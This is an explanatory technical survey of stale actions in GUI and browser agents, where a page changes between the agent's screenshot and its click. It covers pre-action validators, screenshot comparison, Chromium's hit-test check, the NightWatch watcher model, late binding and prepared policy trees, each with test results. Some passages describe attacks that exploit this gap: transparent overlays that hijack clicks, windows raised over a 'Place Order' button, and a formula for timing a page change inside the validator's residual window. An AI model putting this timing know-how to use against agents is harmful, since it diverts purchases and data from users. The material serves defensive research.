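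The three agents that resisted layout changes all act on elements. If the intended element is still on the page, the action reaches it wherever it has moved. If the element is gone, the action usually fails instead of reaching a different one. An agent that resisted a layout change therefore avoided the wrong target, but it didn't necessarily finish the task.

Reading the page's structure does not by itself keep a click on its target. Like WebVoyager and Browser-Use, Midscene receives both a screenshot and structured information about the page, but it converts its choice into screen coordinates before it clicks. The coordinates don't identify the element, so if the layout then shifts, the click lands on whatever has moved there. Midscene failed all five layout cases, as did the agents that see only screenshots. It is the only one of the ten agents that reads structure but clicks by coordinate,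 so this comparison rests on a single agent. The result is still what the binding condition predicts, since the browser receives only the coordinates.

Jiang and colleagues also added a reminder to be careful about page updates to the instructions of OpenAI's sample agent, then ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The reminder brought no measurable improvement, and every case still failed at least once. A warning can make the model more cautious, but it doesn't give the model a newer view of the page. They propose a validator outside the model that checks the page just before each action.

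### Limits and later tests

DynWeb measures what happens when a page changes between the agent's observation and its action, but not how often this occurs. The constructed pages change on a schedule chosen to make the agent fail, so the failure rate of 125 in 140 does not estimate the risk on an ordinary website. Su and colleagues' measurements of how often the area around a target changes are a better guide to that risk.

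There are also fewer than 140 independent results, because the seven agents that click by coordinates all fail the layout cases for the same reason. The comparison of agents records only a pass or a failure for each case, not a rate. Two of the real cases are hard to pass because the prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap change every few seconds, so an agent that needs several seconds to answer will often report an old price. Finally, the agents are versions from late 2025. A faster model might act before some of the scheduled changes, but a click by coordinates would still miss a button that has moved.

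A later experiment repeats the layout case with a newer model and many more trials. In Chen and Wang's Displaced Button task, a banner appears two seconds after the page and pushes the "Continue" button down while the agent is reasoning. The model Qwen3.8-27B chose the right button, but its click at the original coordinates missed in all 100 trials. When the harness took the button's new position from a later screenshot and changed nothing else, the click hit in all 100, so the outdated coordinates caused the misses. The task doesn't include an agent that acts on element references, so it supports DynWeb's finding about coordinates but not the advantage of references.

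Benchmarks have only recently begun to measure failures caused by stale observations. Chen and Wang reviewed nine established benchmarks that use live applications, including OSWorld and WebArena. In all nine, the application can change while the agent computes, but only AgentStudio can penalize an agent for acting late, through an optional time limit.

Several newer benchmarks make change part of the task. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, an extension of OSWorld in which relevant events can occur between two of the agent's observations. The main difficulty is acting sensibly on incomplete information, and the benchmark doesn't record timing. Neither does LivingScreen, which uses continuously playing short videos. DynaCU-Bench and AAPT, a test by Dong and colleagues, count late actions as failures, but according to Chen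 and Wang, the benchmarks' scores don't distinguish an agent that acted on outdated information from one that answered too late. Element references could help the first agent if its target had moved, but the second would need to respond faster.

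## Checking the screen just before acting

The harness can check for changes that the model would miss even with a warning in its prompt. In pre-execution validation, the harness reads the environment again after the model chooses an action, and blocks the action if something relevant has changed. Ordinary code can do this fast enough to leave only about a tenth of a second in which a change can go unnoticed. Deciding which changes are relevant is harder.

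### Logging changes in the browser

Jiang and colleagues built their validator from two interfaces that browsers offer to any script on a page. A MutationObserver reports changes to the DOM, such as elements that appear or disappear, new text and new attribute values. A ResizeObserver reports changes in an element's size, which can happen without any edit to the DOM, for example when an image finishes loading and takes up more room. The check works as follows:

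1. The harness captures an observation for the model and attaches both observers to the page.
2. While the model plans, the browser logs every change that the observers report.
3. The model returns an action. Just before carrying it out, the harness inspects the log.
4. If the log is empty, the harness removes the observers and performs the action.
5. If the log contains any record, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user that the page has changed.

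On the ticket page, a script replaces "$500" with "$700" while the model is reasoning. The log records the text change, so the harness cancels the purchase. The harness doesn't compare the price with the user's $600 limit, so it would also cancel the purchase if the price had fallen to $450.

The observers watch only attributes that affect what an element means or whether anyone can use it, such as its link address, its accessibility label, and whether it is disabled or hidden. They don't record a new background color, for example. They cover embedded documents only if these come from the same site, which avoids some false alarms from advertisements but leaves out payment forms that a shop embeds from its payment provider.

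Other changes go undetected by accident. A ResizeObserver reports an element's size but not its position, so a carousel sliding sideways may leave no record unless the page also changes a watched attribute. A login code that expires on the server also leaves no record if the page stays the same. The procedure also assumes one action per observation. If the model returns several actions at once, the first may change the page, which would make the harness cancel the second.

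Jiang and colleagues added the validator to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 DynWeb cases ten times. They counted a case as failed if a stale action got through in any run. The agent failed all 14 cases without the validator, whether or not its prompt included the warning, and failed none with the validator. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

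With no failures in 140 runs, the true failure rate on these cases is probably below about 2%. But the test counts only stale actions that got through, so a harness that refused every click would also score 0%. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the protected agent finished its task or how often the validator stopped a click that was still right. Finishing must have been difficult on some of the pages. Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap change constantly, so the log will almost never be empty after ten seconds of reasoning. If a login page displays a countdown that changes every second, the validator would stop the agent from entering the code even while it is valid.

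### Comparing screenshots on the desktop

Observers in a web page can't detect a system notification that covers the browser, and they don't exist in a file manager or a spreadsheet program. Wenpeng Xu's *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* describes a desktop check that uses screenshots instead, called PUSV (pre-execution UI state verification). Just before a click, the harness takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the model used. PUSV has three layers, any of which can stop the click.

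The first layer cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point from both screenshots and computes the structural similarity of the two squares, a standard measure of how closely images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1, and PUSV stops the click if the score is below 0.92. Xu measured scores of at least 0.97 in normal use and an average of 0.54 when another window covered the target.

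The second layer compares the rest of the screen. It counts the pixels whose gray value has changed by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, and stops the click if they make up more than 0.2% of the total.

The third layer compares lists of open windows and stops the click if a new window's title contains a word such as "alert", "security" or "warning".

The three layers together take less than 0.1 seconds, and the screenshot takes about half of that. Xu estimates that asking a model to check the screen again would take about 5 seconds, nearly as long as the original gap.

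He tested PUSV with Claude Opus 4.6 against attacks that change the screen during the gap. In 135 trials, a new window appeared. In another 45, a hidden window came to the front over a "Place Order" button. PUSV stopped the click in all 180. It failed against a third attack, in which a transparent element covers the web page, intercepts the click and sends the order form to the attacker.

| Attack | Trials | Stopped by the target comparison | Stopped by the whole-screen comparison |
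|---|---|---|---|
| Banner in a corner of the screen | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Dialog in the middle | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Window that fills the screen | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Transparent element in the web page | 45 | 0 | 1 |

The two pixel comparisons were enough to stop all 180 visible attacks. The window list alone would have caught the dialog, but it missed the hidden window because that window was already on the list when the agent took its first screenshot.

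The 180 successes include some clicks that would have reached the right button without PUSV. When Xu ran the corner banner without PUSV, it never diverted a click, because it was too far from the target. Under the definition of a stale action, these clicks were valid and stopping them was a false alarm, although a security tool may reasonably stop when an unexpected window appears.

The transparent element defeats PUSV because it leaves the two screenshots identical. PUSV stopped one click in those trials, but only because an unrelated animation in the browser triggered it. Xu proposes adding a fingerprint of the DOM to detect such attacks. Jiang and colleagues' observers already watch the DOM, but they might miss this attack too, because a script activates the transparent element by changing its display style, which is not among the attributes that Jiang and colleagues name.

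Comparing two screenshots also cannot detect anything that appeared and disappeared between them. In a trial with another model, Qwen3.6-plus, the agent took 35 seconds to act, but the attacker's window closed after 30, so PUSV allowed the click. Xu counts this as a miss, although the window was no longer in the way. If a dialog opened and closed within a web page, the browser log would contain both changes, and Jiang and colleagues' validator would cancel the click even though it had become safe again.

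### Which changes should stop a click

A check that cancels the click after any visible change can keep an agent from acting on a busy page. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the agent takes time Δ between looking at the page and clicking. After each cancelled click, it looks again and needs another Δ. An attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λΔ), so the agent needs e^(λΔ) attempts on average. With a gap of 6.51 seconds, that is 1.2 attempts if the page changes every 30 seconds on average and 3.7 if it changes every 5 seconds. If it changes every 2 seconds, a single click takes 26 attempts, or nearly three minutes.

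Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements that refresh, and other dynamic parts of a page, can trigger their validator unnecessarily. They suggest that websites keep advertisements away from the main controls and avoid needless layout changes. This would also help human visitors, but an agent can't count on websites doing it.

PUSV tolerates small changes. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, its limit of 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, the area of a square 64 pixels wide. A clock or a blinking cursor normally stays below that limit. A 300 by 250 pixel advertisement, which is a common size, covers 18 times the limit, so replacing one will usually stop the click.

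A price change, however, can alter as few pixels as a new minute on the clock. When a ticket goes from $500 to $700, one digit changes. Even if that digit takes up 20 by 30 pixels, at most 600 pixels change, about a seventh of the limit. If the price is outside the square around the click, PUSV lets the purchase go ahead. Even inside the square, one digit may not lower the similarity enough to stop it. Lowering the limit enough to detect the new price would make PUSV stop for the clock too.

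Xu reports no false positives in 30 trials without an attacker. With so few trials, the true false positive rate could still be almost 10% per action. At that rate, an agent would have an 86% chance of stopping needlessly at least once in a task with 20 actions.

The choice of test screens limits the result more than the number of trials does. Xu set the whole-screen limit on a clean Ubuntu desktop, and less than 0.04% of pixels changed during the trials without an attacker. The trials with the transparent element also test for false alarms, because the attack changed nothing visible. With each of the three models, an animation on a simple checkout page changed 0.4% of the pixels and stopped one click in 45. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs, by contrast, the screen changed noticeably before about one step in six. PUSV's clean record comes from nearly still screens, so it is weak evidence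 of how PUSV would perform on a news site or a desktop with a video call.

Some false alarms happen because the harness makes its first observation too early. If a page is still loading when the harness attaches its observers, the rest of the loading will cancel the next action. Waiting for the page to settle first prevents this. Chromium (2025), the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, includes such a wait in its code for AI agents.

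Chromium's code also has a narrower check that ignores most of the page. The browser keeps the agent's last observation and looks up which element was at the chosen point. Just before the click, it runs a hit test to find the element that would receive a click there now, and compares the two. If the action names an element instead of a point, the browser checks whether something else covers it. Chromium defines separate error codes for a target that has disappeared, one that has changed into a different element, and one that is covered, so an agent can learn why an action failed.

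This test still passes when an advertisement refreshes elsewhere on the page. It should detect Xu's transparent element, because it identifies the element that would receive the click, regardless of appearance. But it doesn't compare text or prices, so it would let the agent buy the ticket at $700.

The protection also depends on a setting. If the setting is off, Chromium records that the element has changed or that something covers it, but clicks anyway. Whatever the setting, Chromium separately checks whether the point now belongs to a different embedded document, and refuses the click if it does. If the agent has no earlier observation, Chromium skips this check because it has nothing to compare.

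The table compares the three approaches, with Chromium's setting turned on. Some entries come from tests, while others follow from how each check works.

| Change during the gap | Browser log | PUSV | Chromium's element check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dialog in the page covers the button | Stops the click | Stops the click | Stops the click |
| A transparent element covers the button | Uncertain | Lets it through | Should stop the click |
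| The ticket price rises | Stops the click | Usually lets it through | Lets it through |
| A large advertisement elsewhere changes | Usually stops the click | Stops the click | Lets it through |
| A login code expires but the page looks the same | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |

A better check for purchases would cover only the target and the few values that justified the action, such as the total at the bottom of the page. The model or a programmer would have to name those values, including any from earlier pages, which all three checks miss because they compare the current state only with the latest observation.

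### The residual window

Even a check that covers exactly the right things leaves a short gap before the action in which the page can change. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds for their validator, compared with a typical planning time of 10 seconds. The harness inspects the log with one command and clicks with another, and the page's own scripts can run between the two. The browser also delivers change records with a slight delay, so the log may still be empty after the page has changed. PUSV has a similar weakness because it needs time to compare its new screenshot, which is already slightly old when the click goes out.

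A page's owner who wants to exploit this window has to predict when the model will finish planning. Jiang and colleagues model this by assuming that the planning time is equally likely to take any value between a and b. The attacker makes one change at time t after the observation. The attack succeeds if the check happens before t and the click happens after it. For a residual window of length w, this means that the planning time must fall between t − w and t. As long as w is shorter than b − a, the attacker's best chance is

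w / (b − a).

With planning times between 10 and 15 seconds and a window of 0.13 seconds, the predicted success rate is 2.6%. When Jiang and colleagues tried the attack, it succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds, and in 3 of 1,000 when the page changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. Both rates are about a tenth of the prediction. This may be because real planning times have no sharp limits and the window varies in length.

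The attacker gets only one attempt per action, because a change that comes too early appears in the log and stops the click. But if the harness automatically observes the page again and lets the model retry, the attacker gets another attempt. With a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give a 26% chance of at least one success. Jiang and colleagues' validator alerts the user after each stop, which makes many attempts unlikely but requires a user to be present. An unattended agent would need a limit on retries.

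Jiang and colleagues also suggest a check after the action, in which a model judges whether the new page matches the intended result. This could catch errors caused by changes to the page between the first check and the action, and let the agent correct them. The second check requires another observation and another model call for every step, and the model's judgment may vary from run to run. It also comes too late to prevent a purchase that the user can't cancel.

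### Proposals for browsers

Only the browser can combine the check and the click into a single operation. Jiang and colleagues propose two ways to do this, both of which an agent would have to request explicitly.

One option is a short freeze, in which the browser would suspend changes to a small region, such as the area around the target, while the rest of the page continued as usual. The harness would freeze the region, check it, click and release it, so nothing could move or cover the target between the check and the click.

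Freezing the page does not stop the server, however. If the airline raises its price during the freeze, the page keeps showing $500 while the server charges $700. Freezing the page the whole time the model is reasoning would make this worse, because it would hide the update the agent needs to see.

The other proposal is for the agent to submit a click with a precondition, such as the target's identity, its position, or a digest of its attributes (a short code that changes when they do). The browser would click only if the condition still held, and otherwise return an error so the agent could look again. If the digest included the displayed price, the purchase would fail once the page showed $700. But the condition would still hold if the server had raised the price and the page had not yet updated, so the server would have to check the price itself to prevent that purchase.

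Chromium's element check resembles the second proposal, since the browser compares the target with the last observation and returns a specific error if they differ. But the browser sets the condition, and an agent can't make it include a price. The check is also internal to Chromium, not a web standard that other browsers have to follow.

The proposed standard WebMCP lets a website offer functions to agents, such as one for checking out, so that an agent can call the function instead of finding and clicking buttons (Chrome for Developers, 2026). In the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, each function has a name, a description and code that the page runs when an agent calls it. The site can also describe the inputs a function expects, mark the function as read-only, or ask the user for confirmation while the function runs. The draft provides neither a freeze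 nor a precondition that the browser enforces.

A website could still build a condition into its own function. For example, an airline could offer a function for buying a ticket that takes a maximum price and refuses the purchase if the current price is higher. The site would then compare the prices after the model had finished reasoning, and there would be no button that could move. But every site would have to write such a function, and the agent would have to rely on the site to enforce the limit. The function would therefore protect against ordinary price updates but not against a site that deliberately overcharges.

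WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome began an origin trial, a temporary test on websites that sign up, with version 149. Microsoft's *WebMCP* lists a trial that expires on November 17, 2026. The draft is not on the World Wide Web Consortium's standards track. According to the WebDX Community Group's *document.modelContext*, at least one browser maker has taken a negative position on WebMCP, and broad support for its current form is very unlikely.

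## Watching for changes while the model is still reasoning

A check just before the action can stop a stale click, but it can't recover the time the model spent choosing it. Suppose a ticket price rises one second after the screenshot and the model reasons for ten seconds. The model spends the last nine seconds planning a purchase based on the old price, and the harness rejects it. The agent then takes a new screenshot and reasons for another ten seconds, during which the price can change again.

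A harness that watches the screen throughout could cancel the reasoning after the first second. How much time this saves depends on how often the page changes. With a check at the end that stops the click after any change, the agent needs e^(λΔ) attempts on average, as calculated above. If the harness cancels at the moment of the change, the number of attempts stays the same but the failed ones are shorter, and the average total falls from Δe^(λΔ) to (e^(λΔ) − 1)/λ. For a gap of 6.51 seconds, this gives:

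| Average time between changes | Time per successful click, check at the end | Time per successful click, immediate cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.1 s | 7.3 s |
| 5 seconds | 24 s | 13 s |
| 2 seconds | 169 s | 50 s |

Cancelling early saves little on a calm page and a lot on a very busy one. But on the busy page the agent still needs most of a minute for one click, because each new attempt takes as long as the last and can also go stale.

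Su and colleagues measured how much reasoning time an agent wasted on 100 desktop tasks. It wasted 15.0 seconds per task with PUSV, the screenshot check that runs once before each click, and 2.5 seconds with their own system, NightWatch, which watches for changes during the reasoning. PUSV rejected about one click per task, wasting around 15 seconds each time. NightWatch stopped the agent about once every two tasks, wasting around 5 seconds each time. It therefore saved time by stopping the agent both earlier and less often.

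### Four events in one step

Two actions with the same delay can fail for different reasons, and the reason determines which remedy works. Chen and Wang therefore divide a step into four events:

- **Environment change (E):** something relevant to the task changes.
- **Observation (O):** a new view of the screen becomes available to the harness.
- **Decision commitment (D):** the action becomes final, and the harness can no longer revise it.
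- **Action receipt (A):** the application receives the action.

The observation-to-action gap is the time from O to A, and D divides it into time for deciding and time for delivery. Chen and Wang distinguish four failures by when the change happens relative to these events. The examples here show those failures on the ticket page.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A $450 offer appears and vanishes between two screenshots | Observing while the model reasons |
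| Stale | A new screenshot shows $700 before the agent commits, but the agent relies on the old one that shows $500 | Letting new screenshots change the pending decision |
| Invalidated | The price rises after the agent commits but before the page receives the click | Delivering the click sooner |
| Late | The sale ends before the click arrives | Responding faster |

In the broader sense defined at the start, most invalidated and late actions are stale too.

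In two of their trials, an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared, and both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation. In the first trial, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so the harness needed to deliver the click faster. In the second, it disappeared before the agent committed, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so the harness needed a fresher screenshot. Measuring the total delay would not distinguish the two cases.

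### Correct and on time, but wrong

Chen and Wang built a test environment, ChronotopeGym, to find out whether a changing screen confuses the model or just makes its answer wrong. It runs each task under three conditions. In Paused, the task stands still while the agent reasons. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as it would in real time, but the task still accepts an action that was right for the first screenshot. In Live, the task itself keeps changing, and the action must be right when the application receives it.

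A drop from Paused to Replay would mean that the changing screenshots confuse the agent. A drop from Replay to Live means that the agent made a good choice based on what it first saw, but the task had since changed.

In the Moving Balloon task, the agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. With Qwen3.8-27B and a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second, the agent succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trials. The results were the same in the Reversing Trading Signal task, where a buy signal changes to a sell signal after two seconds. The agent met the deadline in both tasks, so lateness can't explain the failures.

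Lateness does explain the result of a third task, Disappearing Notification, where the agent again fell from 100% to 0%. The agent took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification lasted four seconds.

Chen and Wang chose the speeds and deadlines, and a given model's response time varies little from trial to trial, so a model tends to succeed in either all trials or none. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often agents fail on ordinary software. Comparing Replay with Live still shows why the agents fail, because the two differ only in the rule for accepting the action.

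### Keeping, restarting or updating the action

When the screen changes while the model is reasoning, the harness can keep the action the model is working on, discard it and restart the model on a newer screenshot, or let the model finish and then update the part that is out of date. Chen and Wang compared all three with Qwen3.8-27B in 100 trials each.

| Change while the model reasons | Keep | Restart | Update |
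|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The balloon results follow from simple geometry. If the balloon moves at speed u and the click arrives a time Δ after the screenshot, the balloon has moved by uΔ. The click hits if uΔ is less than the distance from the chosen point to the balloon's edge. At 2 pixels per second the balloon was still under the original click, and at 4 it had moved away.

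A restart gives the model a newer screenshot, but the balloon keeps moving, so that screenshot becomes outdated too. At 2 pixels per second, restarting turned a hit into a miss. It more than doubled the response time, adding up to 6.1 seconds, so the second click had a longer gap than the first. If the balloon jumps only once, its new position stays correct however long the model takes, and restarting works almost every time.

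Updating the action's arguments avoids the second model call. Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, separates the operation the model has chosen, such as "click the red balloon", from its arguments, such as the coordinates. Just before Chronotope commits the action, ordinary code finds the balloon in the latest screenshot and replaces the coordinates. The code can also leave an argument blank and fill it in at that moment, which Chen and Wang call late binding. An update took a median of 1.2 milliseconds, during which a balloon moving at 8 pixels per second covers about a hundredth of a pixel.

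The update still has to find the right thing. With a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the update raised success from 0 to 69 of 100 trials. Chen and Wang also had to write the updating code for each task, so a general agent would need a way to work out which parts of any action to refresh. They point out that using another large model for this would bring back the delay.

Updating an action's details doesn't help when the reason for the action no longer holds. In the trading task, the agent decides to buy based on a signal. If the signal reverses, the controller could refresh every detail of the order and would still buy when it should sell. On the ticket page, an update could do harm. If a purchase form includes the expected price, an updater might replace $500 with $700, and the airline would accept an order it would otherwise have refused. Chronotope therefore first checks whether the operation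 still makes sense, and restarts the model if it doesn't. That check is also specific to the task, and the new decision takes long enough for the signal to reverse again.

### Interrupting the model

NightWatch, the system of Su and colleagues, uses a small second model to decide when a change matters. The watcher has 0.8 billion parameters and never chooses what the agent does. The harness captures ten frames per second, and when enough pixels change, it asks the watcher some of 16 fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared. The watcher returns a probability for each answer, and fixed thresholds turn these into one of three interventions:

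1. **Interrupt.** While the agent's model is reasoning, the harness cancels it if the watcher gives at least a 50% probability that a dialog, an error message or a different page has appeared. The agent starts the step again from the current screen.
2. **Void.** Just before the action, the harness discards it if the watcher is at least 80% sure that the target has gone, changed or become covered, or that a new dialog has opened.
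3. **Wake.** After the action, the harness takes the next screenshot as soon as the watcher is at least 99% sure that the screen has settled, instead of waiting for a fixed time.

In one test, the agent had to acknowledge alarms on a server-monitoring page. A second server turned red about a second after the agent began reasoning about the first. The harness interrupted the model, and the agent acknowledged the new alarm in time. In a game, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The harness voided the click, which would have landed on orange.

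The questions are the same for every application, so the designers don't have to write new code for each task, but the watcher can miss some changes. A ticket price that rises from $500 to $700 is not a dialog, an error or a different page, so it probably wouldn't interrupt the model. It could cancel the click only if the price is in the small area around the button that the watcher compares. The final check also takes about a quarter of a second, longer than the pixel and browser checks, which leaves slightly more time for something to change after the check begins.

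A page that keeps changing could interrupt the agent forever, so NightWatch allows at most two interrupts and two voids per step. This limit keeps the agent moving, but a third change in the same step may not stop it.

### What NightWatch improves

Su and colleagues tested NightWatch three times on each of 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, and on 49 browser tasks from DynaCU-Bench. The agent's own model was either MiMo-V2.6-Flash or the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduced DynaCU-Bench to test agents on pages that change by themselves, such as live dashboards, carousels and games.

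| Benchmark and model | Success without NightWatch | Success with NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, MiMo | 66.3% ± 4.5 | 68.0% ± 3.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified, Qwen | 56.3% ± 2.1 | 58.7% ± 1.2 |
| DynaCU-Bench, MiMo | 39.5% ± 4.2 | 44.2% ± 5.1 |
| DynaCU-Bench, Qwen | 34.7% ± 5.4 | 34.7% ± 4.1 |

None of these differences clearly exceeds noise. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs. For MiMo on DynaCU-Bench, they imply a standard error of about 3.8 points on the 4.7-point difference, and with so few runs, only a difference of roughly 10 points would be convincing. When Su and colleagues reimplemented the ordinary agent's fixed two-second pause in their own harness, it scored 33.3% instead of 39.5%. That 6.2-point gap between two versions of the same waiting rule is larger than the gap between NightWatch and the ordinary agent.

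The time savings are better established. On OSWorld-Verified with MiMo, the time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by 33%, from 197.4 to 132.7 seconds per task (p = 0.026). Total time fell by only 8% because reasoning takes up most of a task.

Almost all of this saving comes from shorter waits. On OSWorld-Verified, the harness interrupted the model 0.48 times per task and voided an action once in about 33 tasks. The share of steps in which the screen changed between screenshot and action also fell, from 17.4% to 8.3%, but 7.0 points of that 9.1-point drop come from screenshots that the ordinary agent had taken while the screen was still moving. Changes at the action's target, which are more likely to spoil a click, were already rare and fell from 1.2% to 0.8%.

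NightWatch reduced stale actions more on DynaCU-Bench, where the harness interrupted 15% of steps and voided actions on about 6%. When Su and colleagues switched off only voiding, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. Success fell from 44.2% to 36.1% without voiding and to 30.6% without interrupts. However, the version without interrupts also scored below the plain fixed pause, which suggests that chance contributed to these numbers too.

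The same tests included nine dashboard tasks on busy pages, each run three times. The ordinary agent succeeded in 19 of the 27 runs, the agent with PUSV in 14 and the agent with NightWatch in 22. Su and colleagues attribute PUSV's false alarms to routine refreshes.

Watching doesn't help when the page changes faster than the model can reason. On 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the agent failed every run, both with and without NightWatch. It needed 9.1 seconds of reasoning per step on these tasks, and the notification or game position it had to respond to often disappeared before it finished.

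### Screenshots taken too early

An observation is premature if the agent takes it before the screen has finished responding to the last action. The agent may press "Buy", see the same page because the confirmation hasn't loaded, conclude that the click failed, and press the button again.

Most agents guard against this with a fixed pause, whose length is a compromise. Let T be the time the screen takes to settle, t the length of the pause and c the cost of a premature observation. The expected loss per step is

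E[max(t − T, 0)] + c · P(T > t).

The first term is the time the agent spends waiting after the screen has stopped changing, and the second is the expected penalty for looking too soon. With the settling times Su and colleagues measured on OSWorld, a 1.22-second pause would be too short about half the time, and a 15.8-second pause only 1% of the time. But the average settling time was 2.14 seconds, so the longer pause would make the agent wait at least 13.7 seconds longer than necessary per step on average.

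Waiting until the pixels stop changing is better, but a page can pause halfway through loading. Su and colleagues trained their watcher to recognize this using recorded screens, which they labeled as settled if nothing changed during the following second. On held-out recordings of actions that had produced no visible change after 0.3 seconds, the watcher would have woken the agent on 183 of 196 final screens, and too early in 1 of 201 cases.

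With this watcher, premature observations on OSWorld-Verified fell from 9.6% to 2.6% of steps. A version that relied on still pixels alone spent 179.8 seconds per task outside reasoning, compared with 113.1 for the watcher. Su and colleagues ran that comparison only once, but the watcher was faster on two thirds of the tasks.

### Whether models recognize a transition

A large model could in principle work out from its screenshots that a page hasn't finished loading or that a window belongs to something else. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested the skills this requires on recordings of people using Linux office software. In 463 cases, a model received three shuffled screenshots and had to put them in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the model had to pick it out without being told whether there was one.

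The best of eight models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave the exact answer in 65.1% of cases without an unrelated screenshot and 65.7% with one. Random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The models' scores for spotting the unrelated screenshot ranged from 12.4% to 97.1%.

A model can spot an unrelated screenshot without being able to tell which of the other two came first. Claude Opus 4.8 spotted 97.1% of the unrelated screenshots, but it both did this and ordered the other two correctly in only 51.4% of cases. When it had found the unrelated screenshot, it therefore got the order right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Two weaker models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, often repeated the order in which they had received the images, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their errors. Giving the models more room to reason made little difference.

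In a second test, Pillai and colleagues showed each model the screen shortly before and after a single action and asked what the action had been. Models recognized clicks well but struggled with keyboard commands, and the best model named the exact keys in only 46.4% of cases. Many keyboard commands barely change the screen. Saving a file, for example, may change a single character in the window's title.

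The test uses recordings, so it doesn't measure how often a live agent misreads a screen. The three screenshots could also be minutes apart, while a live agent usually knows the order of its own screenshots. But an agent that can't tell from two screens whether its file was saved is likely to have trouble deciding whether a screen is still changing. This supports giving that job to a specially trained watcher.

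### Showing the model what happened in between

Li and Shi record the screen between the agent's screenshots to catch events the agent would otherwise miss. Their Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI) samples the screen about three times per second and adds up to five changed frames to the agent's next observation. It also transcribes speech. At each step, AOI has the model write a short description of what is new, and this description stays in the context after the harness removes the images.

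One task asks how many of five customer reviews contain the word "excellent". The page shows one review at a time, so no single screenshot contains the answer. With AOI, the agent described the reviews as they passed and answered correctly in its third step.

On all 100 dynamic tasks of DynaCU-Bench, AOI raised the success of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 38% to 82%, but the extra frames themselves contributed little. Li and Shi added the parts one after another:

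| What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|
| One screenshot per step | 38% |
| A structured prompt with a list of page elements | 57% |
| The same, plus frames from between steps | 58% |
| The same, plus transcribed speech | 64% |
| The same, plus written descriptions | 82% |

The frames became more useful once the model described them. With speech and descriptions already in place, adding frames raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 10 points. On Gemini 3 Flash, however, removing the frames raised success from 45% to 57%. Li and Shi attributed this to the number of images, which made the model's clicks less accurate regardless of what the images showed. How AOI selected frames made no measurable difference, and random selection worked as well as the other methods.

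AOI can't prevent a stale action, because the new frames reach the model only with its next observation. If the ticket price rises while the model is reasoning, AOI records the rise, but the model sees the new $700 price only after the agent has bought the ticket. AOI can even lengthen the gap between observation and action. Games were the only group of tasks where results tended to get worse, and Li and Shi attribute this to the time AOI adds to each step.

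Su and colleagues' tests fit this account. They ran AOI without the list of page elements and on tasks without speech, and with MiMo it scored 37.4%, no better than the ordinary agent's 39.5%.

### Deciding before the change

An agent that would otherwise respond too late can reason in advance. While the screen isn't changing, Dong and colleagues have the model prepare a policy tree, which is a set of conditional actions. Each branch specifies what might appear, what to do if it does and how long that response remains valid. When the screen changes, the same model only has to pick the matching branch, which requires much less text than working out an action. The harness drops any choice that arrives after the branch's deadline or matches no branch.

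In their test, a prompt appears briefly and asks for one of three keys. With 650 milliseconds to respond, the prepared agent succeeded in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary agent in 21. With 500 milliseconds, the prepared agent succeeded in 28 trials and the ordinary agent in none. Neither pressed a wrong key. Agents that tried to predict the prompt but still wrote out their action after it appeared never succeeded, so the benefit came from writing the action beforehand, not from prediction alone.

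Preparing the branches made the agent generate 3.2 times as much text per trial. The screen must also stay unchanged long enough for the agent to prepare them, about 2.4 seconds for the model in this test. If the branches leave out a possible outcome, the agent may choose the wrong branch. Dong and colleagues saw wrong key presses when they allowed too few branches for the number of outcomes.

Only two of the six models examined showed the advantage with the method as designed. The others chose too slowly, wrote invalid trees or chose the wrong branches.

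A prepared branch can handle a change of purpose that an updated argument can't. For the trading signal, the model could write "buy if the signal says buy, sell if it says sell" before either signal appears. For the ticket, it could write "press Buy if the price shown is at most $600, otherwise stop". The harness would read the price after the model had finished reasoning, leaving a few tenths of a second in which the price could still change.

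The model must be able to predict the possible outcomes and the right response to each. On 39 DynaCU-Bench tasks with deadlines, the prepared agent solved six and the ordinary agent seven. The four that only the prepared agent solved were dashboard tasks with predictable responses. The five that only the ordinary agent solved involved several steps in sequence, or a value or position that appeared too late to include in the tree.

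## How coding agents detect files changed since they were read

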